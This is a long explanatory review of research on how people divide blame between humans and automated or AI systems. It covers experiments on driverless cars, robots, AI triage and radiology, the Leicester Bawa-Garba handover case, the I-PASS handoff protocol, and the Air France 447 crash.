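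A company that automated for this reason would take a risk. In Kneer and Christen's study, the general got more blame for sending a machine, and McManus's participants shifted blame to executives once no driver or soldier was closely involved. The law may not protect the company either. Under a Shenzhen regulation that Zhai and colleagues describe, the owner or user of a car with nobody in the driver's seat compensates the victim first, and can recover the money from the manufacturer or seller only if the car was defective. A company that runs driverless vans would therefore pay for their crashes even though it had no driver to supervise.

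Employees who work beside a machine may also blame themselves more. Nyilasy and colleagues asked some participants to imagine being the bank employee whose team had made a harmful lending error. These participants took 7 to 10 points more of the responsibility, out of 100, when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person. They did so because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act, not because they saw it as having less of a mind. Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński found much the same among marketing managers facing ethically doubtful decisions, as Poznań University of Economics and Business reports in *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability in an industry built on passing the buck?* An employer might welcome this if it makes staff check the machine more carefully, but staff may also accept blame for a system that someone else chose and that they could do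 little to correct.

### How delegation compares with taking over

People tend to blame a machine less than a person in the same position, whichever way the task passes. The AI pilot was blamed less than the human pilot, and Awad's machine drivers were blamed less than the human beside them. The machines were still blamed a good deal in both cases. Participants in the United States and Germany rated the AI pilot's *moral* responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, which is a problem for Avery's idea that people do not think a machine can do wrong.

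Control also affects blame less than it should. Drivers who were less able to take over got no less blame, and passengers in driverless cars got more blame than taxi passengers, even though participants thought both groups of passengers had equally little control.

When a machine is blamed less than a person would be in the same role, the results differ on whether the human involved is blamed more. In Awad's shared cars, the human was blamed about as much as when sharing the car with another human. In the bombing case, the general was blamed more. One plausible reason is that the general chose his pilot, whereas Awad's drivers did not choose to share the car with a machine. Someone who hands over a task can be at fault for choosing a bad delegate as well as for failing to step in, but a driver who takes over in a rainstorm has usually made no such choice just before the crash.

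People also blame manufacturers more easily after a delegation. Avery's participants kept blaming the driver even when they could blame the developers or the company instead, while Zhai's participants put most of the responsibility for a driverless car's crash on its maker or operator. When the car has handed back control, there is a person at the wheel to blame. After a delegation, the nearest person is a passenger, a customer or a commander far from the scene. People blame that person for choosing to rely on a machine, a choice that may have been made long before anything went wrong.

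## Experiments that disagree about who is blamed

In several experiments, participants blamed the machine as much as the person, or more. This is evidence against a general tendency to blame the human, which would show up in every kind of story. Anyone who believes in a nearest-human bias therefore has to explain when it appears.

### When only one party has done wrong

Peng Liu and colleagues (2021) wrote stories about crashes in semi-autonomous cars, which drive themselves while a person supervises. In some stories the automated system caused the crash, and in others the driver did. Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed the driver for a crash the driver caused, the Society for Risk Analysis reports in *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*. They also judged the automation's crash more severe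 and less acceptable, and thought its victim should get more compensation, whether the crash injured or killed someone.

Liu and colleagues suspect that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings, such as anger, and that these feelings increase blame. In an earlier field experiment, they gave 300 people a ride in a semi-autonomous car, and the passengers afterward trusted such cars more and felt less negative about them. If negative feelings do increase blame, people who have had such a ride should also blame the automation less after a crash.

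*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* is consistent with this, as it found higher blame for machine drivers (p = .014 in its first study, with 198 participants). Participants also blamed drivers less for mistakes in complex situations than in simple ones, so they took the difficulty of the task into account.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found no difference between people and machines. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm (a standard of proper conduct), by about the same amount for both kinds of agent. The studies could have missed a small difference. If the participants were spread evenly over the studies and each judged only one kind of agent, a simple comparison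 would detect an effect the size of Avery's bail result (d = 0.41) about five times in six, but would often miss a smaller one.

In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, and again it did not matter which was the machine. So people may blame one party less because another is guilty, without favouring people or machines.

### Robots described as autonomous

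Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan varied the robot's autonomy. Their 164 participants read 18 stories about failures by teams of people and robots in warehouses, hospitals and the military, and divided the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings. They generally blamed the human most. They gave a non-autonomous robot almost as little blame as the surroundings, but gave an autonomous robot almost as much as the human. According to NC State, participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous and the person was only monitoring it.

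Participants may have been lenient toward the humans in some of these stories. Wells quotes an example in *Humans don't love work robots, and that could create a productivity paradox*. A warehouse robot acting without human help brings the wrong parts to an inspection station, which delays a shipment. Wells describes the robot as clearly to blame, but it "had been incorrectly stocked earlier that day", so a person may have made the original mistake. The harm is also only a late delivery, whereas most of the car stories involve a death or a collision.

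Furlough's ratings were relative, but Dawtry and Callan (2023) used separate ratings in *Hazardous machinery*. In their first study, 145 people read about workplace and other accidents, such as a worker impaled in the shoulder by a metal rod that a machine was moving. Dawtry and Callan described the same equipment as either a "machine" or an "autonomous robot".

Labelling the equipment an "autonomous robot" raised its blame by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, but raised the blame of the manager responsible for safety by only 0.03 (95 per cent interval −0.08 to 0.15). In another study by the same researchers, participants blamed a military robot more for a civilian's death when it was more sophisticated, but blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about equally regardless of its sophistication. Autonomy can therefore make a machine seem more blameworthy without reducing the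 blame placed on the person responsible for its safety.

### A person who could have stepped in

The experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) concern a nurse working with an AI called Astra, which sorts arriving patients by urgency. Astra wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, 260 participants each read one of three versions. The nurse was "in the loop" and had to approve each decision, "on the loop" and stepped in only when necessary, or "out of the loop", with no control once the system was running. Participants then rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse, the hospital's IT staff (who designed the system) and the hospital's board (which commissioned it).

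Participants rated the nurse about the same whether she had to approve every decision or only step in when needed, but far lower when she was out of the loop (d above 1.39). With a difference that large, if we picked at random one participant who read that she was out of the loop and one who read that she was in or on it, the second would rate her higher at least 83 times in 100. Participants' ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed when she was out of the loop, presumably upwards, but by less (d above 0.73). Astra's rating hardly changed.

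Participants apparently gave little weight to whether a nurse approved each decision or only watched for errors, even though an approving nurse has to look at every case and a watching nurse may never have looked at the one in question. Regulators and scholars consider this distinction very important. The first experiment had fewer than 90 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference, but the second repeated the comparison with twice as many participants and found the same general pattern.

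The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied the quality of the design. A well-designed system met two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed for meaningful human control. It responded to the reasons that the people in charge would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the system failed these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but did not hold the nurse less responsible. The effects on the staff and board were modest, equivalent to a d of about 0.3 and 0.4 respectively, although the researchers call them pronounced.

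The nurse's unchanged rating suggests nearest-human bias only if the bad design made Astra's error harder for her to catch. If she could still see that the patient was seriously ill, a fault in the software is a poor excuse for not acting. If she had to rely on a score that nobody at the hospital understood, she had less chance to correct the error and should have got less of the blame.

Other evidence suggests that the mere possibility of stepping in affects blame. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that participants blamed a human more when a machine had a manual mode, even if the human lacked the time or ability to use it. Blaming someone more for a manual mode they could not use is a clear error by Porter and colleagues' standard of an achievable duty. The finding also gives engineers an awkward choice, because a manual mode increases the blame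 on the human, but people prefer to have one even when it costs more and the AI is more efficient.

A professional role may have a similar effect. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a crash involving a self-driving ambulance. Although the crew did not have to touch the wheel or pedals, 21 respondents held the crew most responsible, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For an emergency run, 19 still chose the crew. Self-protection cannot explain the result, because the respondents were judging people who do the same job as they do. But the sample was small, and the survey did not include a comparison with an ambulance driven by a colleague.

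### The same work with a human or an AI colleague

In four experiments with 1,801 participants, Nyilasy and colleagues replaced the machine with a person, which neither the triage experiments nor Furlough's did. In their scenario, an audit traces an error to a lending team, made up of either two people or one person and an AI, but doesn't identify which member made it. Participants divided the responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100.

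When participants judged somebody else, they gave an employee working with another human between 51 and 55 points, close to an even split. They gave an employee working with an AI about 64 or 65. This is among the best evidence that a machine partner raises a human's *share* of the blame. The gap was about as large for a filing error that caused some overtime as for falsified financial information. However, the researchers did not preregister the experiments, and the relative ratings are ambiguous in the same way as Avery's.

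In the second experiment, working with an AI added about 12 points to the employee's share, and the AI's perceived lack of freedom to act accounted for about five of those points. In the fourth, the researchers asked how much of a mind the teammate had, including whether it could tell right from wrong. The AI scored much lower than the human colleague, but the scores did not significantly predict responsibility. This result counts against Avery's explanation, because the ability to tell right from wrong is close to what he calls perceived moral capacity, though only one of the four questions in the combined score asked about that ability.

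Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, found a much smaller difference. They asked 813 managers to check and sign off on documents that contained errors. The documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The managers then divided accountability among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system. This is a handoff of information, with the manager as the recipient.

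When an AI tool wrote the draft, managers took 59 per cent of the accountability and gave the tool 14 per cent. When a person called Alex wrote it, the managers' share was about three points lower, the AI's share almost disappeared, and the team's rose by 12 points, presumably because Alex belonged to the team. The researchers report no significant average effects on any of their main outcomes. Managers seem to have kept most of the accountability in both cases and given the drafter a similar share, whether person or machine.

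*Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the experiment as evidence that workers shift blame to AI colleagues. That is true only for managers whose organisations already list AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart, 23 per cent of those first surveyed. When the drafter was called an AI employee instead of an AI tool, the share of blame these managers assigned themselves fell by about nine points, and they became worse at catching errors. Across all managers, that share fell by less than two points. Nobody in the experiment was harmed, and managers were judging themselves, so the result may not apply to jurors judging a stranger.

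### Comparing the designs

The table compares the main experiments with those of Awad and Avery.

| Experiment | Who erred | Did the human have to supervise? | Machine's autonomy | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Machine or driver, in different stories | Yes | Drives under supervision | Compared between crashes | More blame for the machine and its maker |
| Meier and colleagues | Whichever agent broke a norm | No | Acts independently | Separate | No difference between human and machine |
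| Furlough and colleagues | Human, robot or surroundings | In some stories | None or full | Relative | Autonomous robot gets almost as much as the human |
| Dawtry and Callan | Unclear, after an accident with a machine | Yes, as safety manager | Called a machine or an autonomous robot | Separate | Robot gets more, manager the same |
| *In the loop, out of sync* | AI, and the nurse if she had control | Varied | Decides with or without oversight | Separate | Nurse gets much less only when out of the loop |
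| Nyilasy and colleagues | Unclear | Not stated | Works as a teammate | Relative | Human gets a larger share beside an AI |
| Awad, missed intervention | Both drivers | Yes, as monitor | Drives or monitors | Separate | Machine gets less beside a human, human about the same |
| Awad, bad intervention | Monitor only | Yes, as monitor | Drives or monitors | Separate | Human and machine get about the same |
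| Avery, bail | Adviser, and the judge who agreed | Yes | Only advises | Relative | Judge gets a larger share after AI advice |
| Avery, cars | Mostly unclear | Yes, after taking over | Drives until the handoff | Relative | Driver gets most of the blame |

Differences in who erred explain much of the disagreement. When only one party has clearly done wrong, people blame that party, and a machine gets about as much blame as a person would, or more. Human partners get a larger share mainly when both parties erred or the story doesn't make clear who did. Participants must then decide what each party should have done, which leaves more room for assumptions about people and machines. Liu's result is therefore compatible with Avery's, because a driver who causes a crash raises different questions from a judge who follows bad advice.

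The duty to supervise also affects blame, as the fall in the nurse's rating shows, but it cannot by itself explain why a human gets more of the blame when working with a machine than with another person. Senior nurses also supervise junior nurses. Supervision could explain the difference only if people think that someone working with a machine has a heavier duty to supervise than someone working with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues argue similarly that people assume humans remain in charge of AI at work even when nobody mentions it. This would also fit Meier's finding, since people have less reason to assume such a duty when the two agents act independently.

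This explanation can fit almost any result in which a human gets extra blame, because participants could always have imagined a duty to supervise. Researchers could test it by telling some participants that neither member of the lending team may overrule the other. If the employee still got a larger share of the blame when working with an AI than with another person, an assumed duty to supervise would not be the reason. The triage story needs a similar comparison, with a junior nurse making Astra's mistake.

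Blame may depend much more on whether a machine made the decision than on how closely somebody supervised it. Furlough's non-autonomous robot was a tool, so participants had little reason to blame it. Astra made the judgment itself in all three versions, and requiring the nurse's approval made no difference to its rating. This distinction would reconcile the two sets of results, although the tasks also differed in many other ways.

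### How the list of parties changes the answer

Another weakness of relative ratings is that a party's share depends on who else is on the list. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a company's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI. Thirty-six per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

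One participant assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was removed, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on the AI's whole share, and the user, the victim or both were assigned more fault than before.

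Much of this could be arithmetic, because a participant who keeps the other parties' blame in the same proportions will raise each party's share when the AI is removed. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the user or victim in 26 of 95 answers. Avery expected something similar to happen to blame that people withhold from a machine, but here the person who gains the blame may be the one the machine harmed. Under comparative fault, that victim would also receive less compensation.

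A two-party scale like Avery's or Nyilasy's does not let participants blame the company or the victim, so some of the human's larger share may be blame they would have put on someone else. But the type of scale cannot explain everything, because the triage researchers also found that design failures did not reduce the nurse's responsibility.

### Conflicts that remain

Meier's participants blamed one agent less when they blamed the other more. Dawtry and Callan's participants did not blame the manager less when they blamed the robot more, and the nurse was blamed no less when the IT staff and the board had also failed. The results may differ because the manager and the nurse were there partly to catch other parties' mistakes, so those mistakes do not excuse them. Meier's agents acted independently and had no such duty. No one seems to have tested this explanation by giving one of two otherwise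 independent agents a duty to check the other.

The findings about monitoring are harder to reconcile. Furlough's participants usually blamed an autonomous robot when the person was only monitoring it, but a nurse who only had to step in when needed was held as responsible as one who approved every decision. Part of the difference might be that Furlough's participants divided a fixed amount of blame, so blaming the robot more left less for its monitor. People may also expect more vigilance when a patient's life is at stake than when a shipment might be late.

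Experiments also disagree about decisions that a person and an AI make together. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) asked 321 participants about such decisions and found that they tended to hold the AI more responsible than its human partner. The study varied whether the outcome was good or bad and whether participants judged as the decision-maker or as an observer. Nyilasy and colleagues instead compared a human working with an AI to a human working with another human, so the two findings are less opposed than they first appear.

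People can take a larger share of the blame when working with an AI than with a colleague, even if the AI gets most of it. In Nyilasy's first experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI took 47.8 out of 100 points of responsibility, leaving slightly more than half for the AI. Those who imagined working with a colleague took 40.8. Nyilasy's observers, however, gave the employee more of the blame than the AI, about 64 points to 36. Brailsford's overall result includes good outcomes as well as bad ones, so some of the AI's larger share there may be credit for success.

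## Handoffs between hospital staff, and from AI to clinicians

Most of the evidence so far comes from invented cases, but hospital staff hand over real patients every day. When a patient dies after a series of mistakes, courts and regulators may have to decide which staff were at fault. Their decisions show who can be blamed when both the sender and the recipient are people.

### What passes at a shift change

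At a shift change, the outgoing doctor or nurse tells the incoming one what is wrong with each patient, what treatment they are having, which test results are due and what to watch for. Staff hand over a typical surgical patient about 15 times in three days, according to *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of research on surgical wards.

Most of the problems come from omissions. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, lists time pressure, interruptions, unclear terms and poor records among the causes. Recipients often fail to notice an omission because they can't tell whether there was no problem or nobody mentioned it. In a survey of 56 orthopaedic staff, reported in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 73 per cent said important information sometimes or often got lost at shift changes.

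Nobody has a reliable figure for how often handovers fail. *Daily handover in surgery* cites one study that linked a quarter of handovers to failures in care, and another that found 7.5 handover problems per 100 patient days. If each patient is handed over five times a day, a failure rate of one in four would mean 125 failures per 100 patient days, so the two studies must have counted very different things.

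### Failed handoffs in malpractice claims

Humphrey, Sundberg and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims*, reviewed a random sample of 498 American claims from 2001 to 2011. They found a communication failure in 49 per cent of the claims, and 40 per cent of those failures involved a handoff, according to ECRI's *To reduce malpractice claims improve communication*, a summary by a patient-safety organisation. That is roughly 98 claims, or one in five of the sample.

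AALNC's *Journal of Patient Safety Study Shows I-PASS Can Significantly Decrease Likelihood* reports that claims with a communication failure cost $58 million in total, compared with $39.1 million for claims without one. That is about $240,000 per claim, compared with $154,000. CRICO's *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims* (2022), a notice from the insurer whose database the researchers used, reports that claims with communication errors were less likely to be dropped, denied or dismissed without payment, which may explain part of the gap.

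The reviewers judged that a handoff tool, such as a standard script, might have prevented 77 per cent of the failed handoffs. This estimate is probably too high. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes the missing information look more obvious than it was at the time, and one of them, Landrigan, also works on a handoff tool called I-PASS. But Humphrey points out in *Improving patient handoffs helps reduce malpractice claims* that claims are only a small subset of the cases where a handoff harms a patient.

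To find out whether the sender or the recipient was blamed for a failed handoff, we need a case in which investigators traced who told whom what, because a count of failed handoffs does not show who was blamed.

### The death of Jack Adcock

Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee paediatrician at the Leicester Royal Infirmary in England, recently back from maternity leave. On 18 February 2011 she volunteered to cover the children's assessment unit because the doctor scheduled there was on a course. Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, arrived at about 10.15 am, limp and unresponsive. His pneumonia had led to sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the immune system attacks the body's own organs. Bawa-Garba diagnosed a stomach bug and dehydration. Jack died at 9.20 pm that day.

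The Court of Appeal's *Hadiza Bawa-Garba v The Queen* (2016) and the BBC's *The struck off doctor* describe several points in the day when information was not passed on as it should have been.

| Time | Sender and recipient | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | Colleagues to Bawa-Garba | An emergency call took her away before the morning handover had finished |
| 10.45 a.m. to 4.15 p.m. | Laboratory to Bawa-Garba | A computer failure delayed the blood results and disabled the alerts for abnormal ones |
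| About 3 p.m. | Nurse to Bawa-Garba | According to the defence, the nurse did not mention Jack's high temperature or the extent of his diarrhoea |
| 4.30 p.m. | Bawa-Garba to the consultant | They later disagreed about how clearly she had described the danger |
| About 7 p.m. | Assessment unit to ward 28 | Bawa-Garba had deliberately not prescribed Jack's usual heart drug, but he still received it |

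The drug enalapril can lower blood pressure dangerously in a dehydrated child, so Bawa-Garba left it off Jack's chart. But the next team cannot tell from a gap on a chart whether the doctor decided against a drug or forgot it. On the ward, Jack's mother gave him his usual dose, with the staff's knowledge, which the court called "entirely understandable". The experts agreed that he should not have had it, and that it may have contributed to his death but did not cause it.

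At 4.30 Bawa-Garba handed over to Stephen O'Riordan, the consultant (a senior specialist) with overall responsibility for Jack. He had not realised that he was on call and had arranged to teach in Warwick that day, so he did not reach the hospital until the afternoon. According to the prosecution, she told him about the pneumonia and a high reading for infection, but raised no other concerns and said that Jack was much improved and "bouncing about". She told the BBC that she also gave him Jack's lactate level, which was 11 (about 2 is normal). Because he asked for repeat blood tests, she assumed that he would see Jack, but he did not.

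O'Riordan testified that he remembered the lactate being high but not whether she had given him the number. He also said nobody had highlighted Jack to him as urgent, septic or someone he needed to see. Both accounts could be largely true. A lactate of 11 indicates a very sick child, while "much improved" suggests the opposite, so someone who hears both has to decide which to act on.

They also disagreed about whose job that was. O'Riordan told the court that a handover passes information from one junior doctor to another, while the consultant makes sure that it gets through. Other doctors told the BBC that a handover is partly meant to let consultants catch what trainees have missed. O'Riordan's view puts most of the fault for a missed warning on the sender, while the other doctors' view has the recipient share it.

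### Who was prosecuted

Prosecutors told Bawa-Garba in 2012 that they would not charge her, but reviewed that decision after an inquest in 2013. They then charged her, the nurse Isabel Amaro and the ward sister Theresa Taylor with gross negligence manslaughter. In November 2015 a jury acquitted Taylor and convicted Bawa-Garba and Amaro, who each received a suspended two-year prison sentence. O'Riordan gave evidence but was not a defendant.

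The judge told jurors that it was not their job to rank the people who might have played a part in Jack's death, and that they must set aside any feeling that the hospital was at fault. The prosecution and the defence had also agreed not to show them the hospital's own investigation, which found six root causes and made 23 recommendations. Like participants in the experiments who rated each party separately, the jurors judged each defendant individually, but against a very high threshold, and only three people were on trial. The verdict means that they thought Bawa-Garba's failings were "truly exceptionally bad", but it doesn't show whether they thought she was more at fault than the consultant or the hospital. When he sentenced her, the judge accepted that there might be some force in the comment that she shared responsibility with others.

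The Court of Appeal refused her permission to challenge the conviction in 2016. A medical tribunal then suspended her for a year instead of striking her off the medical register, partly because of the hospital's failings. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, appealed against the suspension as too lenient. In *General Medical Council v Dr Bawa-Garba* (2018), the High Court struck her off, and one judge wrote that "the holes in the patient's safety net cannot reduce her personal culpability."

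Seven months later, in *Hadiza Bawa-Garba v The General Medical Council* (2018), three senior Court of Appeal judges restored the suspension. They held that the tribunal, when deciding Bawa-Garba's sanction, could consider "the range of persons bearing responsibility for that tragedy", along with staff shortages, computer failures and deficiencies in handover. But they left her conviction in place and described the hospital's failures as only peripheral to the jury's decision on her guilt.

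### Did the blame settle on one person?

Criminal blame fell on a doctor and a nurse who had both cared for Jack directly, while the public argument was mostly about the doctor. No machine was an alternative target for blame. A computer did fail, but it only carried results and made no judgment about Jack. So legal blame can concentrate on the staff nearest a patient without the psychology Avery proposes for machines. Elish's explanation applies more easily, because the rules of a criminal trial directed attention to individuals and away from the hospital.

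It is harder to say whether this was nearest-human bias. Much of the prosecution's case concerned the morning, when Bawa-Garba had a limp child in front of her and a blood test that the prosecution's expert said any competent junior doctor would have recognised as a sign of shock. She could have phoned a consultant and did not. Those failures were within her control. But her own expert said that the symptoms were subtle, and she was covering the emergency department and a ward as well as the unit. Porter and colleagues' standard requires a duty to be compatible with a person's other duties, and it is doubtful that hers were. The High Court said that a trainee close to becoming a consultant should have been able to cope with such a day.

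The Leicester case also differs from Avery's car crashes in who was blamed. In the crashes, participants blamed the recipient, who was driving at the time. In Leicester, the sender at the 4.30 handover was convicted, and the recipient, who was senior to her, was not charged. If people simply blamed whoever had taken over last, the recipient should have been the one convicted.

Such prosecutions are rare. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018), a review prompted by doctors' alarm, counted 47 healthcare professionals prosecuted since 1994. Juries convicted 23, and courts later overturned four of the convictions. The review's chairman, Norman Williams, wrote that when things go wrong in healthcare "it is rarely the result of one individual's error". The GMC's *Independent review of gross negligence manslaughter and culpable homicide* (2019)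 reported that many doctors feel vulnerable working in strained services, where they sense that individuals "can too easily be blamed" for mistakes arising from wider failures. It recommended that when a doctor faces a criminal investigation, outside authorities should also examine the doctor's department. Neither review judged Bawa-Garba's case.

### The I-PASS protocol

I-PASS is a script for handoffs, named after its five steps. Suppose a doctor is handing over a child with pneumonia. She begins with illness severity, saying whether the child is stable or likely to get worse. She then gives the patient summary, which covers why the child is in hospital, what has happened since and what the treatment is. The action list sets out the jobs still to do, such as checking a blood result at six o'clock. For situation awareness and contingency planning, she says what might go wrong and what to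 do about it, such as calling intensive care if the child's oxygen level falls. In the last step, synthesis by receiver, the recipient repeats the main points back so that the doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

CRICO's *Structured Patient Handoff* reports that Humphrey and colleagues found that failed handoffs most often left out severity and contingency plans. At the 4.30 handoff in Leicester, the script's last step, in which the receiver repeats the plan aloud, might have helped most. If the consultant had done this, Bawa-Garba would have learned that he did not intend to see Jack. The first step, stating severity, might have helped less, because she mistakenly believed that Jack was getting better and would probably have passed that belief on.

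*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of I-PASS in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. Trainee paediatricians received the script and communication training, and senior doctors observed their handoffs. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, and preventable adverse events (injuries caused by errors) fell by 30 per cent. According to *I-PASS reduces medical errors during patient handoffs*, the share of trainees who said they had received handoff training rose from 60.3 to 98.9 per cent, and trainees had no less time for patients and their families.

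The researchers compared each hospital with itself before and after the change, so anything else that improved care in those years could explain some of the fall. They also introduced all parts of the change at once, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the script from the effect of having a senior doctor watch.

A later study covered 32 hospitals of different kinds, for adults as well as children, with much less outside money and support. Adverse events fell by 47 per cent, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you*. It is encouraging that the programme worked in ordinary conditions. The fall was larger than in 2014, but the researchers counted events from error reports, which depend on how readily staff report, so it does not mean that the programme worked better.

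### When the sender is an AI

In the Leicester case, prosecutors could charge the person who gave the handoff. If a program had produced the reassuring summary at 4.30, they could have charged only the people who relied on it or supplied it.

Radiologists already receive information from machines in this way. An AI marks a possible abnormality on a scan, and the radiologist confirms or rejects it. The radiologist can look at the same scan the AI analyzed, whereas Avery's judge cannot see how a risk score was produced. But the AI may not be able to explain why it marked the area, and it cannot correct a radiologist who has misunderstood its output, so the last step of I-PASS has no equivalent.

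Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied how jurors might judge a radiologist who disagrees with an AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Their 1,334 American participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In one of the story's five versions, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

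When a radiologist missed a brain bleed, 72.9 per cent of participants held the radiologist liable if the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0 per cent if the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. These percentages come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology.

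The harsher judgment may be fair. A correct warning gives a radiologist a better chance of finding the bleed, so people should expect more of a radiologist who received one. However, participants knew the warning was correct, while the radiologist had to judge whether it was, so some of the extra blame may come from hindsight.

When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms (a false discovery rate of 50 per cent), the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. They may have reasoned that a radiologist should not have to trust an AI whose flags are wrong half the time. But the same rate means that each flag has an even chance of marking a real bleed, which is a good reason to look carefully. Lawyers for either side could use the error rate in court.

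The experiment did not test how participants would judge a radiologist who overruled a human colleague's correct warning about the bleed. They might blame the radiologist even more, since a colleague's opinion may seem harder to dismiss. The results therefore show that ignoring a correct warning increases blame, but not that a machine's warning affects blame differently from a colleague's.

In a follow-up study published in 2026, Bernstein's team varied how the radiologist read the scan. In every version, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist missed it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 75 per cent of participants faulted the radiologist, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. When the radiologist had read it twice, 53 per cent did. As with the drivers in Avery's crash reports, blame depended partly on what the person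 had done. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

### The easiest party to sue

Bernstein warns that a radiologist who misses something an AI has flagged could be in a worse legal position than one who misses it without AI. The patient has little reason to sue the AI's maker, because the product worked. The flag is also likely to be in the patient's records, where a lawyer can use it as evidence against the radiologist.

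If the AI also missed the abnormality, the patient could sue the maker, but would probably have to show that the product was defective. The miss alone may not be enough, since even a good product misses some abnormalities. Suing the radiologist is still simpler, since half or more of Bernstein's participants held the radiologist liable in this situation too. The triage experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond radiology, because their participants held a nurse about as responsible when she only had to watch the AI as when she approved each of its decisions.

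Clinicians who expect this may protect themselves by accepting flags they believe are false. A radiologist who accepted every flag from the AI in Bernstein's story would send as many healthy patients as patients with real bleeds for further tests or treatment. Reading each scan twice protects radiologists better, but it uses some of the time that hospitals buy AI to save. Radiologists often cannot make that choice alone, because their employers decide which AI they use and how many scans they must read each day.

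## Three accidents and who was held responsible for them

Prosecutors in the Leicester case had no machine to blame, but automation was doing some or all of the flying or driving shortly before people died in the crash of Air France Flight 447, an Uber test car's collision in Arizona and a Tesla crash in Florida. Investigators, prosecutors and jurors had to decide how much to blame the person at the controls. Only the Air France pilots had just taken over from the automation, as the Uber and Tesla drivers were supposed to be supervising it.

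### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, as it crossed a belt of tropical storms at about 35,000 feet. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and two co-pilots had to fly by hand. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier.

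The timings in the table come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, which investigates air accidents for the French state.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot in the right-hand seat says "I have the controls" and soon pulls the nose up sharply |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
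| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left works again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust but keeps raising the nose |
| 97 seconds | The captain comes back. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose. The crew never lowered it for long enough. They had an easier option before the stall. A procedure for unreliable airspeed already existed, and the aircraft would have kept flying if they had held its attitude and thrust steady. But in less than a minute, the climb had taken the aircraft outside the conditions in which it could fly. A minute after that, according to the BEA, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation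 could perhaps have recovered.

The disconnection alarm alerted the pilots that they had to fly, without indicating why. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but no message on the cockpit screen reported this. The screen listed consequences instead, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to fear that they were going too fast when they were slowing down.

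Some of the automation also stayed on after the autopilot disconnected. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's display that show where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. At one stage it indicated that the nose should go up, and the investigators think the pilot may have followed it. The stall warning was even more misleading. It cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings it relied on as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

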